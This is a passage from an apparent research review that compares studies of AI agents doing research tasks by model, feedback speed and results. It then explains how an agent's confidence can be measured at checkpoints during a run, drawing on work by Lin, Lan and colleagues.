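The studies differ in their models, their tasks and the speed of their feedback, so no single comparison between them isolates a cause.

| Study | Models | Feedback during the run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 20, up to Claude Opus 5.5 | Clear score, usually within 10 minutes of finishing an experiment | Best model more efficient than experts |
| Owen and Bye | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | Clear score after long training runs | At most 15% of the published gain |
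| Ding and Feng | Three low-cost models | Profit after 180 simulated days | Below the optimiser |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Experimental results and AI reviews, no fixed score | Original researchers rejected both papers |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B | Immediate observations | Evidence ignored in 68% of runs |

The age of the models explains part of the difference. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Opus 5.5, so results for GPT-4o are a poor guide to current agents. But the task must also matter, because Claude Opus 4.8 failed on both unpublished research questions even though its TasteVal multiplier of 0.84 was statistically indistinguishable from the expert baseline.

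One important difference between those tasks is whether the agent has a clear score to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on four problems by hiding the scoring rule and the scores. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop was statistically significant. The experts did not attempt these versions, so hiding the score might have slowed them too.

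A clear score was not enough in Epoch AI's test, but the standard was also higher than in TasteVal. SDPO is a successful invention that researchers chose to publish, while the experts in TasteVal had 40 hours of computing time and may not have achieved a comparable success.

Slow feedback limits how much any agent can adapt. An agent that plants two waves of crops can use finished results to change its plan only once, whereas quick scoring on TasteVal allows many changes. But the crop test used weaker models, so comparing the two tests can't separate the effect of feedback speed from that of model ability. A tester could isolate the effect of speed by running one model on TasteVal twice, once with scores after every experiment and once with scores released in two batches.

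### Confidence during a run

To decide whether to continue, replan, ask for help or stop, an agent needs to estimate how a run is going while it can still act. A confidence rating given only at the end helps the user decide whether to trust the report, but by then the budget is spent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods of estimating an agent's uncertainty and proposes a way to test such estimates during a run.

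An agent's confidence in each step doesn't show how likely the whole run is to succeed, even when that confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an agent takes ten steps per run, reports 90 per cent confidence in each, and is right on 90 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, about 35 per cent of its runs contain no error. If the errors all fall in the same runs, 90 per cent of runs contain none, and if every run contains exactly one error, no run is error-free.

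Lin and colleagues therefore measure calibration at chosen steps, or checkpoints, by comparing the agent's confidence that the whole run will succeed with the share of runs that do. Each checkpoint needs its own figure because pooling them can hide miscalibration. Suppose an agent always reports 70 per cent confidence. Of the runs still going at step 10, 80 per cent succeed, but at step 40 only 60 per cent do, because the easy runs have finished. If equal numbers of ratings from the two checkpoints are pooled, the agent appears perfectly calibrated, although it is overconfident late in the run. Lin and colleagues found late overconfidence hidden in this way when they tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

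Even an accurate estimate of the current plan's chance of failure is not enough for an agent to decide what to do next. Lin and colleagues argue that the agent also needs to know how much a change of plan would improve the outcome. Suppose the job-training agent, whose interval runs from −1 to 9, estimates a 30 per cent chance of reaching a firm conclusion. If a second archive holds four times as many comparable records, adding them would cut the interval's width by more than half, and searching the archive is probably worthwhile. If no other records exist, the same estimate is a reason to stop and report that the data are insufficient to answer the question.
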